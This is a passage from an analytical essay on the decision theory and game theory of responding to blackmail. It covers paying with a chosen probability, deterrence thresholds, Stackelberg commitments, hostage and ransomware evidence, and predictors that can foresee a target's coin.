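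Governments that pledge never to negotiate over hostages have the same problem. The survey *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) describes the conditions that Lapan and Sandler found in 1988 for such a pledge to work. One is that the terrorists gain only from successful negotiation. A fanatical group might take hostages even when it believes the pledge, because a failed mission still brings publicity or martyrdom.

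### Blackmailers who come back

The formula covers only a single payment, but a blackmailer who has been paid once can demand money again. *Money Or Reputation* (Leppämäki, 2025) models this problem, and an earlier version appears in the doctoral thesis *An Economic Theory of Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing in Organisations* (1997). In each period, the victim decides how much to pay, and the blackmailer then either reveals the secret, which ends the game, or keeps it and can demand more in the next period.

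In the thesis's model, if nobody else would pay for the secret, the victim pays nothing and the blackmailer keeps quiet because revealing it would bring no reward. If a tabloid would buy the secret, the victim makes an endless series of small payments. Their size depends on what the blackmailer could get from the tabloid, after costs, not on how much the victim values privacy. The payments also include a premium, since otherwise the blackmailer could take the victim's money and then sell the story.

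Suppose the tabloid's offer is worth 100 and the blackmailer values money a year from now at 90% of money today. Payments of about 11 a year would be just enough to keep the blackmailer from selling, because the remaining payments are always worth 100 to the blackmailer. Flipping a coin to decide whether to pay would not deter this blackmailer, who can sell to the tabloid and so loses nothing if the victim refuses.

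*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion about a country that demands concessions under threat of war. When neither side can commit, a continuous stream of transfers appeases the aggressor more effectively than a lump sum.

It matters whether a target who uses a coin tosses it once or for every demand. Suppose the countess tosses once and, if it lands on paying, also pays every later demand. If the baron values each payment at 90% of the one before, the whole series is worth 100 to him, ten times the first payment. Her threshold then falls from 91% to 50%, and the mayor's falls from 4.8% to about 0.5%.

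If the target randomizes again for each demand, the threshold is still q*. Each demand is then a separate gamble with the same gain and loss. If the target pays with a probability below q*, the blackmailer loses on average each time, so repeating the demand doesn't make blackmail profitable. A target that has paid once should therefore randomize again at the next demand instead of letting the first payment decide its answer.

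A target that does intend to keep paying can't judge g from the size of the first demand. Choi and Thum's *The Economics of Repeated Extortion* (1998) studies corrupt officials who demand money from businesses and cannot promise not to demand more once the owners have invested. When the owners have no choice of technology, the officials can lower their first demand enough that the prospect of later ones deters no additional businesses. A blackmailer could likewise start with a modest sum because more demands will follow.

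### When the target has to guess

A target that doesn't know the blackmailer's payoffs can end up paying too often if it relies on its best estimate of them. Suppose that every potential blackmailer would gain 20 from the mayor's payment. Half of them would lose 1 from a refusal, and the other half, who risk prison, would lose 39. The average loss is 20, which gives a threshold of 50%. But paying half the time would not deter the blackmailers who would lose only 1, as the fair coin showed. Deterring everyone requires a paying probability below 1/21, the threshold for that group.

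The target should therefore calculate the threshold from the smallest loss and the largest gain it considers plausible for a blackmailer. If the mayor is confident that any blackmailer would lose at least 2 from a refusal and gain at most 38 from payment, the threshold is at least 2/40, and the mayor can safely pay just under 5% of the time. If the mayor knows only that the blackmailer would lose something from a refusal, any positive probability of paying might be too high, so the mayor should always refuse.

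Money is an imperfect guide to these figures. A blackmailer with urgent debts might value a payment at far more than its amount, which lowers the threshold. One who dreads prison might be deterred by a much smaller chance of exposure than the likely fine suggests. The cautious calculation needs bounds on how much the blackmailer cares about the outcomes, and the target may have no good evidence for those bounds.

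### Committing to a mixed strategy

Economists have studied such commitments as leadership games, or Stackelberg games. One player, the leader, commits to a pure or mixed strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and chooses the best reply. The target is the leader even though it acts last, because the blackmailer predicts its policy before deciding whether to make the threat. A tax office does something similar when it audits a random share of returns. Audits are expensive, so it wants to do just enough of them to make cheating unprofitable. Likewise, the target wants to refuse just often enough to make blackmail unprofitable, because refusing an actual threat leaves it worse off than paying would.

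von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that the ability to commit to a mixed strategy does not hurt the leader in a two-player game. They compare the leadership game with the version in which both players choose at the same time. The leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its payoffs in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. They are also at least as high as in any correlated equilibrium, where the players may coordinate by following a shared random signal.

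If the mayor and the blackmailer chose at the same time, they might end up in either kind of equilibrium, one where the mayor loses 10 or one where the mayor loses nothing. A mayor who can commit is sure to lose nothing. But this guarantee is for two players, and von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more. A mayor can't rely on it when facing several blackmailers who have the same secret and watch how the others fare.

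The result still allows the best commitment to be deterministic. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), which builds on von Stengel and Zamir's work, shows that in two-player games without certain kinds of ties, an optimal deterministic commitment forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's best reply. The blackmail game has such a tie, because paying and refusing lead to the same outcome when there is no threat. The conclusion still holds, because the mayor's refusal and the blackmailer's silence are best replies to each other.

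Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best strategy to commit to. For each act the follower might choose, they find the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make the follower willing to choose that act. They then pick the best of these strategies for the leader. With two players and known payoffs, a computer can do this efficiently, even in large games. With three players, or when the leader is unsure of the payoffs, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends this work to leaders who can also commit to transfers that depend on the outcome.

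Among the policies that lead the blackmailer to threaten, the mayor does best by always paying, which costs 10. Every paying probability from zero up to the threshold keeps the blackmailer away and costs nothing, so the mayor should choose one of these. As long as the blackmailer never threatens by mistake, the method gives no reason to prefer paying with some probability over never paying.

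## When is paying sometimes better than never paying?

A target gains nothing by randomizing against a single blackmailer who knows q exactly and cares only about profit, because any q below q* deters the threat. A countess who would pay with probability 0.9 is just as safe from such a baron as one who would never pay.

The two policies do equally well under these ideal conditions, so a small departure from the conditions can make either policy better. If the countess has overestimated the threshold, using the coin may attract threats that a flat refusal would have prevented. If some threats come whatever she does, using the coin will usually spare her the exposure that refusing would bring.

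### Threats that come anyway

As before, let e be the probability that a threat arrives even though the target's policy makes it unprofitable. Suppose for now that e is the same for every q below q*. A threat costs the target r with probability q and h otherwise, so its average loss is

e[qr + (1 − q)h] = e[h − q(h − r)].

The agent loses more by refusing a threat than by paying (h is larger than r), so this loss falls steadily as q rises. It jumps at q*, where profit-seeking blackmailers begin to make threats too. The best policy that still deters them is to pay with a probability just under q*. A UDT agent should prefer this to firm refusal whenever e is above zero, because it wants the policy with the best average result, and that average includes the stray threats.

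The table gives the target's average loss per threat received. These figures, and any later ones without a named source, are original calculations from the payoffs already introduced.

| Target | Never pay | Pay with a probability just under q* | Always pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 100 | 95.7 | 10 |
| Countess | 100 | 18.2 | 10 |
| Target of mechanical blackmail | $1,000,000 | about $1,998 | $1,000 |

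The table leaves out how often threats arrive, and only for that reason does always paying look best. A target that always pays receives a threat every time, while the others receive one with probability e.

The coin barely helps the mayor, who can pay only 1 threat in 21 and still suffers the full harm from the other 20. The countess can pay 10 threats in 11, which removes more than four fifths of her loss.

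She would do better if she could recognize unresponsive blackmailers, pay them, and refuse everyone else. A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* proposed a rule of this kind, with an exception for blackmailers whom somebody had deliberately made stubborn. Under that rule, a stray threat would cost the countess only 10. The coin reduces her expected loss from 100 to 18.2, which is 91% of the reduction she would get from the rule. In general that fraction is q*, so the coin is a good substitute for telling blackmailers apart only when the threshold is high.

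### Mechanical blackmail with a coin

In the version of mechanical blackmail with a fallible predictor, Yudkowsky and Soares set the predictor's error rate at 0.09%, so never paying loses $900 on average and always paying loses $1,000. A target that pays with a probability just under 99.9% loses about $1,998 on average when blackmailed, but it is blackmailed only 0.09% of the time, so its expected loss is about $1.80.

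About nine of the ten thousand targets get letters. If they all refuse, they lose $9 million in total. If they all use the coin, there is about a 99% chance that all nine pay, for a total of $9,000. Otherwise, somebody's coin lands on refusal and that person loses $1,000,000. Their average total loss is about $18,000.

The coin also changes the point at which the target should give up on deterrence. A target that can only pay or refuse should always pay once e exceeds 0.1%. With the coin available, always paying is better only if e exceeds about 50%. The reason is that the small risk of refusing a letter costs about $999 on average, nearly as much as the payment itself. Each letter therefore costs a coin user about twice what it costs someone who always pays, and the coin is worth using as long as it prevents at least half of the letters. In general, the limit rises from r/h to

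r/[q*r + (1 − q*)h].

For the countess, this raises it from 10% to 55%. For the mayor, it goes from 10% to only 10.4%.

These results bear on Schwarz's complaint that an FDT agent accepts ruin to save a trivial sum. When the blackmailer has a lot to lose, an agent that has committed to the best probability of paying gives in to almost every threat it receives, as Schwarz thinks it should. The disagreement remains in full when the blackmailer risks little, because the agent must then refuse nearly every time.

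### Blackmailers with different stakes

Targets rarely know which kind of blackmailer they will meet. Let F(q) be the share of potential blackmailers who would threaten a target that pays with probability q. The unresponsive ones make threats even at q = 0, so F(0) is their share. A target that meets one potential blackmailer at random has an average loss of

F(q)[qr + (1 − q)h].

Game theorists call this kind of problem a Bayesian Stackelberg game. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) defines it as a game in which the leader commits to a mixed strategy, chance then draws the follower's type from a fixed distribution, and each type makes its own best reply.

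If there are only a few types of blackmailer, F stays constant between their thresholds and jumps at each one. Raising q between two jumps attracts no new threats and reduces the expected loss from each threat. The best q is therefore either 1 or just under one of the thresholds, so the target has only a few policies to compare.

Suppose that 5% of the mayor's potential blackmailers are unresponsive. The rest are split evenly between the two kinds described earlier: those who would lose 1 from a refusal, whose threshold is 4.8%, and those who would lose 39, whose threshold is 66%. If the mayor pays just under 4.8% of the time, he deters both kinds and loses 4.8 on average. If he pays just under 66% of the time, he deters only those who would lose 39, and loses 21 on average. If he always pays, he loses 10. Of these three probabilities, he should therefore choose the one just under 4.8%.

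The answer changes if blackmailers with little to lose make up less than about 7% of the responsive group. If they make up 2%, for example, paying just under 66% of the time costs 2.8. The mayor then does better to put up with threats from these few, because deterring them would mean refusing almost everyone else who makes a threat. Choosing q to deter every plausible blackmailer is safe for a target that doesn't know how common each type is, but it can be expensive.

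In a large population, the thresholds may vary continuously. The next table compares two possible distributions, with the mayor's losses set at r = 10 and h = 100. In both, 5% of blackmailers are unresponsive. F(q) is 0.05 + 0.95q in the column for evenly spread thresholds and 0.05 + 0.95q⁴ in the column for mostly high thresholds.

| Paying probability (q) | Average loss, evenly spread thresholds | Average loss, mostly high thresholds |
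|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 13.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.26 | 22.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 28.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Never paying is best when thresholds are evenly spread. When they are mostly high, the best policy is to pay about 26% of the time, which gives an average loss of 4.16.

To see why, consider a target that moves from never paying to paying 1% of the time. The average cost of a threat falls from 100 to 99.1, or by 0.9%. The change is worthwhile only if the number of threats rises by less than about that proportion. With evenly spread thresholds, the share of blackmailers who make threats rises from 5% to 5.95%, an increase of nearly a fifth. With mostly high thresholds, it hardly moves. In symbols, a small probability of paying beats refusal if

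F′(0)/F(0) < 1 − r/h,

where F′(0) is the rate at which threats increase as q first rises above zero.

The better policy depends on how many blackmailers have almost nothing to lose. When thresholds are evenly spread, 9.5% of potential blackmailers have a threshold below 10%, so they would gain more than nine times what they risk. In the other population, only about one in ten thousand do. Firm refusal suits a target whose likely blackmailers send thousands of threats at little risk to themselves, while a target whose blackmailers would risk prison or their own exposure does better to pay with some probability.

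With evenly spread thresholds, the coin is never the best policy, however many unresponsive blackmailers there are. The loss curve arches upward between its two ends, so the loss is always lowest at one end. The target should refuse if fewer than 10% of blackmailers are unresponsive and always pay if more are.

### What hostage-taking suggests

Kidnappings provide some evidence of how threats respond to a policy. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) explains that kidnappers may not know that the United States refuses to make concessions to terrorists, may not believe it, or may not care. The database he uses lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, who probably didn't understand the policy, carried out 18 of the kidnappings. Another 118 were by unknown perpetrators, most of whom seem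 to have been criminal gangs who wanted cash and didn't care whether it came from a government or a family.

The policy has not meant complete refusal in practice, either. Jenkins summarizes a 2016 study by Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler, in which kidnappers won concessions in 23.1% of cases involving American hostages between 1978 and 2000, and in 10.7% between 2001 and 2013. Other governments probably made some of these concessions, and the US government secretly made some. For ten countries with a reputation for paying, the rate between 2001 and 2013 was 23.8%. Kidnappers who looked only at this record would have seen two groups of countries that each paid some of the time.

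Researchers disagree about how much the difference matters. Brandt and his coauthors estimated that kidnappers' negotiating successes led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, whose 2015 study of jihadist groups Jenkins also reviews, found that a person's nationality did not seem to affect the chance of being kidnapped. But the groups killed 47% of their American hostages, compared with 12% of those from other Western countries.

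If only the hostages' lives counted, these figures would support paying at least some of the time. A fall in the death rate from 47% to 12% would outweigh any increase in kidnappings of less than about fourfold, and even the highest estimate is well below that. But this comparison overstates the case for paying. Jenkins thinks the groups' hostility to the United States explains much of the American death rate, and the comparison leaves out the fact that ransoms have been a main source of money for several terrorist organizations.

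Jenkins concludes that kidnappings decline most where authorities catch the kidnappers and break up their groups. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet such kidnappings are uncommon there because the kidnappers are so likely to go to prison. The threshold formula gives the same result. If the risk of arrest reduces a kidnapper's expected payoff by A, whether or not the family pays, the threshold rises from k/(g + k) to (k + A)/(g + k). Once A exceeds g, kidnapping is unprofitable even if every family pays.

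### Leaving a margin

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the target knows the threshold and the blackmailer knows q. In practice, the blackmailer has to estimate q, and the target has to estimate g and k. An error in either estimate can lead the blackmailer to threaten a target that is trying to stay just under q*.

A recent theorem shows that this weakness is typical of mixed commitments. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another reply that is just as good for the follower but worse for the leader. They prove that, for almost all payoffs, there is a single optimal commitment, which is either deterministic and stable or mixed and unstable. The blackmail game with stray threats is an example. If an indifferent blackmailer can be trusted to stay quiet, the mayor's best commitment is to pay with probability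 exactly q*. With e at 5%, the mayor then loses 4.8 on average. But the blackmailer does equally well by making the threat, which raises the mayor's average loss to 95.7.

Stepping back slightly from q* removes the tie, but Bulinski and colleagues warn that a leader who stays too close to it is still vulnerable to a follower who makes small mistakes. They recommend methods that assume the follower may choose any reply that is nearly the best. Suppose, for example, that a blackmailer might make a threat even if it expects to lose an amount up to d. To be safe, the target must keep q below

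(k − d)/(g + k).

If d is 1, the countess's limit falls only from 90.9% to 90%, but the mayor's falls to zero because the mayor's blackmailer never has more than 1 to lose.

The target also has to consider the chance that it has the threshold wrong. With e at 5%, a mayor who pays just under 4.8% of the time saves about 0.2 compared with refusing. If the true threshold is a little lower, the blackmailer is certain to make the threat, and the mayor loses about 91 more than if he had refused. So the coin is worth using only if the chance of such a mistake is below about one in 400. Compared with refusing, the countess saves 4.1 if she is right and loses 13.2 if she is wrong, so she can accept up to a 24% chance of error.

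In mechanical blackmail, the target can leave a wide margin and still keep most of the benefit. The table below uses e = 0.09% and a demand of $1,000. Its last column shows how much the blackmailer would have to lose from a refusal for the policy to deter the blackmail.

| Paying probability (q) | Target's average loss | Blackmailer's loss from a refusal must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 | $0 |
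| 0.5 | $450 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $91 | $9,000 |
| 0.99 | $10 | $99,000 |
| 0.998 | $2.70 | $499,000 |
| Just under q* | $1.80 | $1,000,000 |

Paying with probability q = 0.9 already removes nine tenths of the refuser's loss. It would be safe even if the blackmailer stood to lose only $10,000, rather than the $1,000,000 that the target had assumed. Raising q from 0.9 to just under q* would save at most another $89, but if the new value turned out to be over the threshold, the target would lose about $2,000. So 0.9 is the better choice if the chance of going over the threshold is more than about 4.5%.

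Uncertainty on the blackmailer's side has a similar effect. Suppose that 5% of the countess's potential blackmailers are unresponsive, and the others estimate q with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of five percentage points. If she pays 90% of the time, she is less than one point below the probability at which threatening her becomes worthwhile. Blackmailers often overestimate q by more than that, so she gets a threat 46% of the time and loses 8.7 on average. She does best by paying about 77% of the time, for an average loss of 1.6. That is more than the 0.9 she would lose if blackmailers knew q exactly, but much less than the 5 she would lose by never paying.

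The mayor can't solve the problem with a margin. If blackmailers' estimates are equally rough, they will sometimes think that a mayor who never pays would pay more than 4.8% of the time. That mayor gets a threat about 21% of the time and loses 21 on average, so always paying, which loses 10, would be better. A target in the mayor's position should make its refusal easier to recognize before it considers the coin.

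The target can be less certain about its own losses, since r and h don't enter into the threshold. This helps when the harm from refusing is hard to foresee. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) uses a game to study when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate over hostages. As *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes the model, the government doesn't know before an incident how much it will lose by refusing, and may regret its pledge if the hostage is important enough. A government using the coin would need to know only its average loss from refusing to compare the coin with refusal. It would still need to prevent kidnappers from singling out the hostages it was most likely to pay for.

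### Groups that blackmailers can't tell apart

Many criminals know nothing about a particular victim's policy. Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, argues that ransomware gangs in effect play a lottery, since they attack whoever is vulnerable and collect from whoever pays. He puts the cost of an attack at $4,200. Drawing on industry reports, he assumes that 54% of attacks succeed in encrypting the victim's data, that 56% of those victims pay, and that the average payment is between about $170,000 and $312,000. On these figures, attackers would break even if only 4.6% of those victims paid the lower ransom, or 2.5% paid the higher one.

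This break-even rate applies to the population as a whole, so individual victims don't need to randomize. If 4% of victims always pay and the rest never do, the attackers earn the same as if every victim paid 4% of the time.

But the actual rate is more than ten times the threshold, and one victim can't change it. A company that resolves never to pay is attacked as often as its neighbours, so its refusal deters no one. If its files are worth more than the ransom, a UDT agent in its place would pay. Refusing makes sense only if enough other victims reason the same way for their combined choices to change the rate.

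A LessWrong post, *Blackmail, continued*, applies this problem to plea bargaining in the United States. In its account, prosecutors threaten defendants with enormous sentences to get them to plead guilty to a lesser charge, and make examples of those who refuse. If every defendant were a UDT agent, all would refuse and the threats would stop. But most defendants aren't UDT agents, and prosecutors can't tell which ones are, so those who refuse receive the harshest sentences without preventing any threats. The post concludes that even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in.

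One commenter suggested that UDT agents could set up a mutual defence fund. Another replied that this would work only if UDT agents made up a significant share of the group, and that ten of them among a thousand CDT agents would still be vulnerable.

Whether ten refusers are enough to protect everyone depends on the threshold. Suppose the thousand CDT agents always pay and the ten UDT agents always refuse, so that 99% of the group pays. In mechanical blackmail the threshold is 99.9%, and a blackmailer who couldn't tell the agents apart would lose about $8,900 on average from each letter. The ten refusers would protect all 1,010 people, and two would be enough. It would take 92 refusers against blackmailers like the baron, and 962 against blackmailers like the mayor's.

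When there are more than enough UDT agents, they don't all have to refuse every time. Let u be their share of the group, and suppose everyone else always pays. The average rate of payment is then (1 − u) + uq, and it stays below the threshold as long as

q < 1 − (1 − q*)/u.

If UDT agents make up half of the group, they can each pay blackmailers like the baron just under 82% of the time and still deter them. If they make up a fifth, they can pay just under 55% of the time. Below a share of about 9%, even constant refusal doesn't deter the blackmailers, so the UDT agents should all pay. Only the UDT agents bear the burden of protecting the group, because a CDT agent who gets a stray threat pays.

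The UDT agents could avoid this burden if blackmailers could recognize them and leave them alone. A commenter on *Blackmail, continued* pointed out that it would not be enough for the agents to identify themselves. The blackmailer would also have to convince everyone else that it could tell them apart from the UDT agents, since people who saw refusers escape unharmed might otherwise start refusing too. A blackmailer that couldn't convince them would have a reason to keep threatening the refusers, even if it knew who they were.

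## What must the blackmailer know about the target's coin?

The calculations so far assume that the blackmailer knows or can estimate q but can't tell how the coin will land. A blackmailer who could foresee the toss would make threats only when the target was going to pay. One who predicted more crudely might threaten a target even when q was so low that the threat had a negative expected payoff.

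### The odds, the toss and the copy

In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice is about to play a game against a robot that acts for Bob, and can pay to analyse the robot first. In "mixed-strategy simulation", she learns the probability that the robot will choose each act, while in "pure-strategy simulation", she learns which act it will choose. If they are playing rock-paper-scissors and the robot picks each move a third of the time, knowing the probabilities doesn't help Alice, but knowing the move lets her win every time.

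A blackmailer who knows only the odds does not threaten a target whose q is below q*. A blackmailer who foresees the toss makes the threat exactly when the coin will land on paying. It never meets a refusal, so the loss it would take from one does not deter it at any q above zero. The target loses r with probability q, or qr on average. A countess who would pay nine times in ten loses nothing to a baron who knows only the odds, but an average of 9 to a baron who foresees the toss. If she always refused, she would lose nothing to either.

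The coin doesn't help even if the blackmailer sometimes misreads it. Suppose that when the coin is going to land on refusal, the blackmailer wrongly makes the threat with probability e. The target's average loss is then

qr + (1 − q)eh.

The expected loss is a weighted average of r (the loss from always paying) and eh (the loss from always refusing), so no coin can beat the better of those two policies.

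Another blackmailer might predict the target by running a copy of it, and make the threat if the copy pays. If the copy tosses its own coin, its answer says nothing about how the real coin will land. The threat comes with probability q, and the target then tosses again, for an average loss of

q[qr + (1 − q)h].

The table shows what the target of mechanical blackmail loses on average to each blackmailer, assuming no other mistakes.

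| Paying probability (q) | Blackmailer knows only the odds | Blackmailer foresees the toss | Blackmailer runs one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $0 | $10 | $9,900 |
| 0.5 | $0 | $500 | $250,250 |
| 0.9 | $0 | $900 | $90,810 |
| 0.99 | $0 | $990 | $10,880 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The blackmailer that runs one copy does the most damage because it often threatens a target that then refuses. The chance of a threat rises in proportion to q, as it did for the mayor when thresholds were evenly spread, and the best policy is again either always to refuse or always to pay.

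When q is 0.5, this blackmailer also loses about $500,000 on average for each letter it sends, because the target refuses half of them. A blackmailer who cared about profit would run the copy many times and use the share of runs that paid to get a good estimate of q. Or it could run 100 copies and send the letter only if all of them paid. A target with q = 0.9 would then get a letter about once in 38,000 cases. The most dangerous blackmailer for the target is one who can copy the target but doesn't realize that the target tosses coins.

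So the coin is useful only against a blackmailer who knows roughly what the odds are and can't foresee the toss. The target therefore has to toss it after the blackmailer has made the threat. Kovařík and colleagues point out that if Bob chooses at random between three robots that each play a single fixed move, either kind of analysis reveals what the chosen robot will do. Similarly, if the countess tosses her coin in January and keeps to the result all year, a baron who studies her in June will usually find that she is certain to pay.

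### Coins that a predictor can foresee

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Death in Damascus problem to show why the source of randomness matters. A traveller meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Death has already perfectly predicted where she will be and will wait for her there. She values survival at $1,000,000.

An FDT agent stays in Damascus, since she will die in either city and staying saves her $1,000. A CDT agent can't settle on an answer, because whichever city she expects to choose, she thinks Death will be there and wants to choose the other. The philosopher James Joyce proposed that she settle into a state of indecision where both cities look equally good. Here, that means staying with probability 50.05% and fleeing with probability 49.95%.

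If the traveller carries this out with a pseudo-random calculation, whose result Death can foresee but she can't, she dies anyway. A truly random coin may look the same to her, but it would give her an even chance of living because Death can't foresee how it will land.

The blog post *Dicing with death* replies to the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version of this problem, in which the traveller can pay a small fee to let a coin decide. The post points out that an undecided mind may itself work like a coin, because something has to break the tie. If Death can foresee neither the coin nor the tie-break, an undecided traveller survives half the time without paying. The coin is worth the fee only if Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. In that case, the post argues, CDT may have no stable recommendation, although tossing the coin is still the best of the unstable options.

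It doesn't matter to the traveller whether Death knows the odds, since knowing that they are even won't help Death choose a city. A blackmail target, however, needs the blackmailer to know the odds, because a blackmailer who overestimates q will make the threat. Indecision might therefore save the traveller, but it would protect the countess poorly, because nobody can tell how often she would pay if she wavered.

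If the target is a computer program, the blackmailer may be able to predict its coin. Most programs get random numbers from a formula that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who has the program and its seed can work out the whole sequence. In mechanical blackmail with e = 0.09%, a target with q = 0.9 loses about $91 on average if the blackmailer can't foresee the toss. If the blackmailer has the seed and makes mistakes at the same rate, the loss is $990, which is more than the $900 the target would lose by always refusing. The researcher in retro blackmail, who kept a copy of the agent's original code, would also have any seed stored in it. The target could avoid this by taking its random number from a physical process, such as radioactive decay, after the threat arrives.

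When Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969, he stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that you will consciously randomize. This rule prevents you from making the predictor unreliable by using a coin, and the predictor loses nothing by it. A blackmailer could adopt a similar rule and threaten everyone who uses a coin, but it would lose money on targets with a low enough q. A blackmailer who cares about profit would therefore have reason to avoid the rule, but a stubborn one might follow it anyway, and a target that expected to meet such blackmailers often should refuse outright. If 5% of blackmailers are unresponsive, the countess's coin is no worse than refusal as long as at most about 24% of the rest follow this rule.

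### A letter that no coin can answer

The earlier letter to the trading agent is an example of XOR blackmail, named after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". Yudkowsky and Soares's version replaces the possible scandal with termites, which would cost a homeowner $1,000,000, and the predictor asks for $1,000. As before, the predictor is honest and sends the letter only if the homeowner has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay.

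The lecture notes *XOR Blackmail* (Melas Kyriazi, 2023) work through an example with smaller numbers. The chance of termites is 10%, the damage is 100, and the letter asks for 10. A homeowner who would pay gets no letter in the 10% of cases where she has termites, and gets the letter and pays in the other 90%. Her average loss is 10 from the termites and 9 from the payments, or 19. A homeowner who would refuse gets the letter only when she has termites, and her average loss is 10.

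Among homeowners who get the letter, those who pay lose 10 and those who refuse lose 100, so an EDT agent pays, as it did in the trading agent's case. Yudkowsky and Soares add that self-knowledge doesn't help, because an EDT agent that is sure it will pay still sees paying as the better news. An FDT agent refuses, as a CDT agent does, but it refuses because its policy affects whether it gets the letter and not whether it has termites.

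Suppose the homeowner tosses a coin to decide whether to pay, and pays with probability q. If the predictor can foresee the toss, her average loss is 10 + 9q, or 14.5 for a fair coin. If the predictor runs a copy of her that tosses its own coin, her average loss with a fair coin is 12.5, but the predictor will sometimes send a false letter. In both cases, her loss is smallest when q is zero. A predictor who knows only the odds can't honestly send the letter, because whether it is true depends on how the coin lands.

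Flipping a coin does not help here because the letter does not cause the harm. In ordinary blackmail, randomizing helps when a threat comes by mistake, since the target then has some chance of losing r instead of h. If a letter about termites comes by mistake, refusing does the homeowner no harm. Her response doesn't affect whether she has termites, so any payment is wasted.

### Learning the odds from a record

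In an online exchange about how an organization should respond to blackmail, one commenter argued that paying some threats and refusing others would achieve nothing, because observers would conclude that "he pays out sometimes" and keep blackmailing the target. The other commenter defended the policy and claimed to have used similar ones in many situations. The target makes a rough, cautious estimate of what the blackmailer could gain, then does enough to cancel that gain, perhaps by informing people the blackmailer knows or threatening an expensive lawsuit. The first commenter replied that the target won't know the blackmailer's costs. The blackmailer's lawyers, for instance, might take a share of any payment and charge nothing if there is none.

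The sceptic is right that blackmailers with lawyers like these have a threshold close to zero, because they have almost nothing to lose. But the defender's measures would give them something to lose. If the mayor could make his blackmailer lose 21 from a refusal instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 4.8% to 51%. The observers' description, "he pays out sometimes", would also fit a countess who pays nine times in ten, and a baron who blackmailed her because of it would lose money on average. To be deterred, he would have to know how often she refuses.

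A single refusal is weak evidence that blackmailing the target is unprofitable. Blackmail is unprofitable against a mayor who pays one threat in 22 but profitable against one who pays one in 20. The first refuses 95.5% of the time and the second 95%, so one refusal hardly helps the blackmailer tell them apart.

A long record would help, but the closer the target's probability of paying is to the threshold, the longer the record has to be. If the countess pays 90% of the time, she needs a record of about 4,400 threats to be about 98% confident that her observed payment rate will stay below the 90.9% threshold. If she pays 77% of the time, she needs only about 37. If the policy is working, only threats from unresponsive blackmailers add to her record. If they make up 5% of potential blackmailers, a record of 4,400 threats would require 88,000 potential blackmailers, and a record of 37 would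 require 740.

The public record may also be misleading, because payments to blackmailers tend to stay hidden, while a refusal may lead the blackmailer to publish the secret. Outsiders would therefore tend to underestimate q, which helps the target until blackmailers start sharing information about past payments.

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a leader whose follower sees only a limited number of the leader's past acts and takes their frequencies to be the leader's policy. In one example, if the follower knew the leader's policy, the leader would get 1/2 by choosing a certain act exactly half the time. Any higher frequency would make the follower switch to a reply that hurts the leader. But a follower who judges by a sample will think the frequency is too high about half the time, and the leader's average payoff falls to zero. More observations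 don't solve this, because the frequency in the sample is still about as likely to be slightly too high as slightly too low.

They prove that this happens generally in games where the leader chooses between two acts, its best commitment is mixed, and its payoff drops suddenly at that commitment. To avoid the drop, they move the commitment slightly inside the region where the follower gives the desired reply. As the record grows, the leader can move closer to the edge, and its payoff approaches what it would get if the follower knew the policy exactly. In simulated security games with five targets to defend, these safer commitments did much better on average than the one that would be ideal if the follower knew the policy exactly, even with many observations. Muthukumar and Sahai also prove that a leader can gain only a little by misleading the follower about its policy, and that the gain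 shrinks as the record grows.

The problem disappears if the best commitment is to a single act, because the target then does the same thing every time. If the mayor never pays, even a record of three threats shows a payment rate of zero. A blackmailer who takes that to be the mayor's true rate will leave him alone, although a more suspicious one may wonder whether three refusals are enough evidence.

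Economists have also studied the value of a reputation for randomizing. In the standard model, a patient player faces a long series of opponents who each play once and can see all its past acts. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that if the opponents think the player might be committed to a certain policy, a sufficiently patient player can do about as well as if it were committed. This holds even for policies that randomize, although the opponents never see the probabilities.

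*Reputation for playing mixed actions* (Pei, 2022) shows that the guarantee can fail for mixed policies if the player knows something that affects its opponents' payoffs. In one example, a firm knows whether its customers would be better off with its good product or a mediocre one. A sufficiently patient firm can secure a payoff of at least 1 if it might be committed to always making a high effort. If the commitment involves even a small chance of a lower effort, there are equilibria in which the firm gets no more than about 3/4. A customer who sees high or intermediate effort may take it as a sign of what the firm knows about the product, rather than as another result of a fixed random policy.

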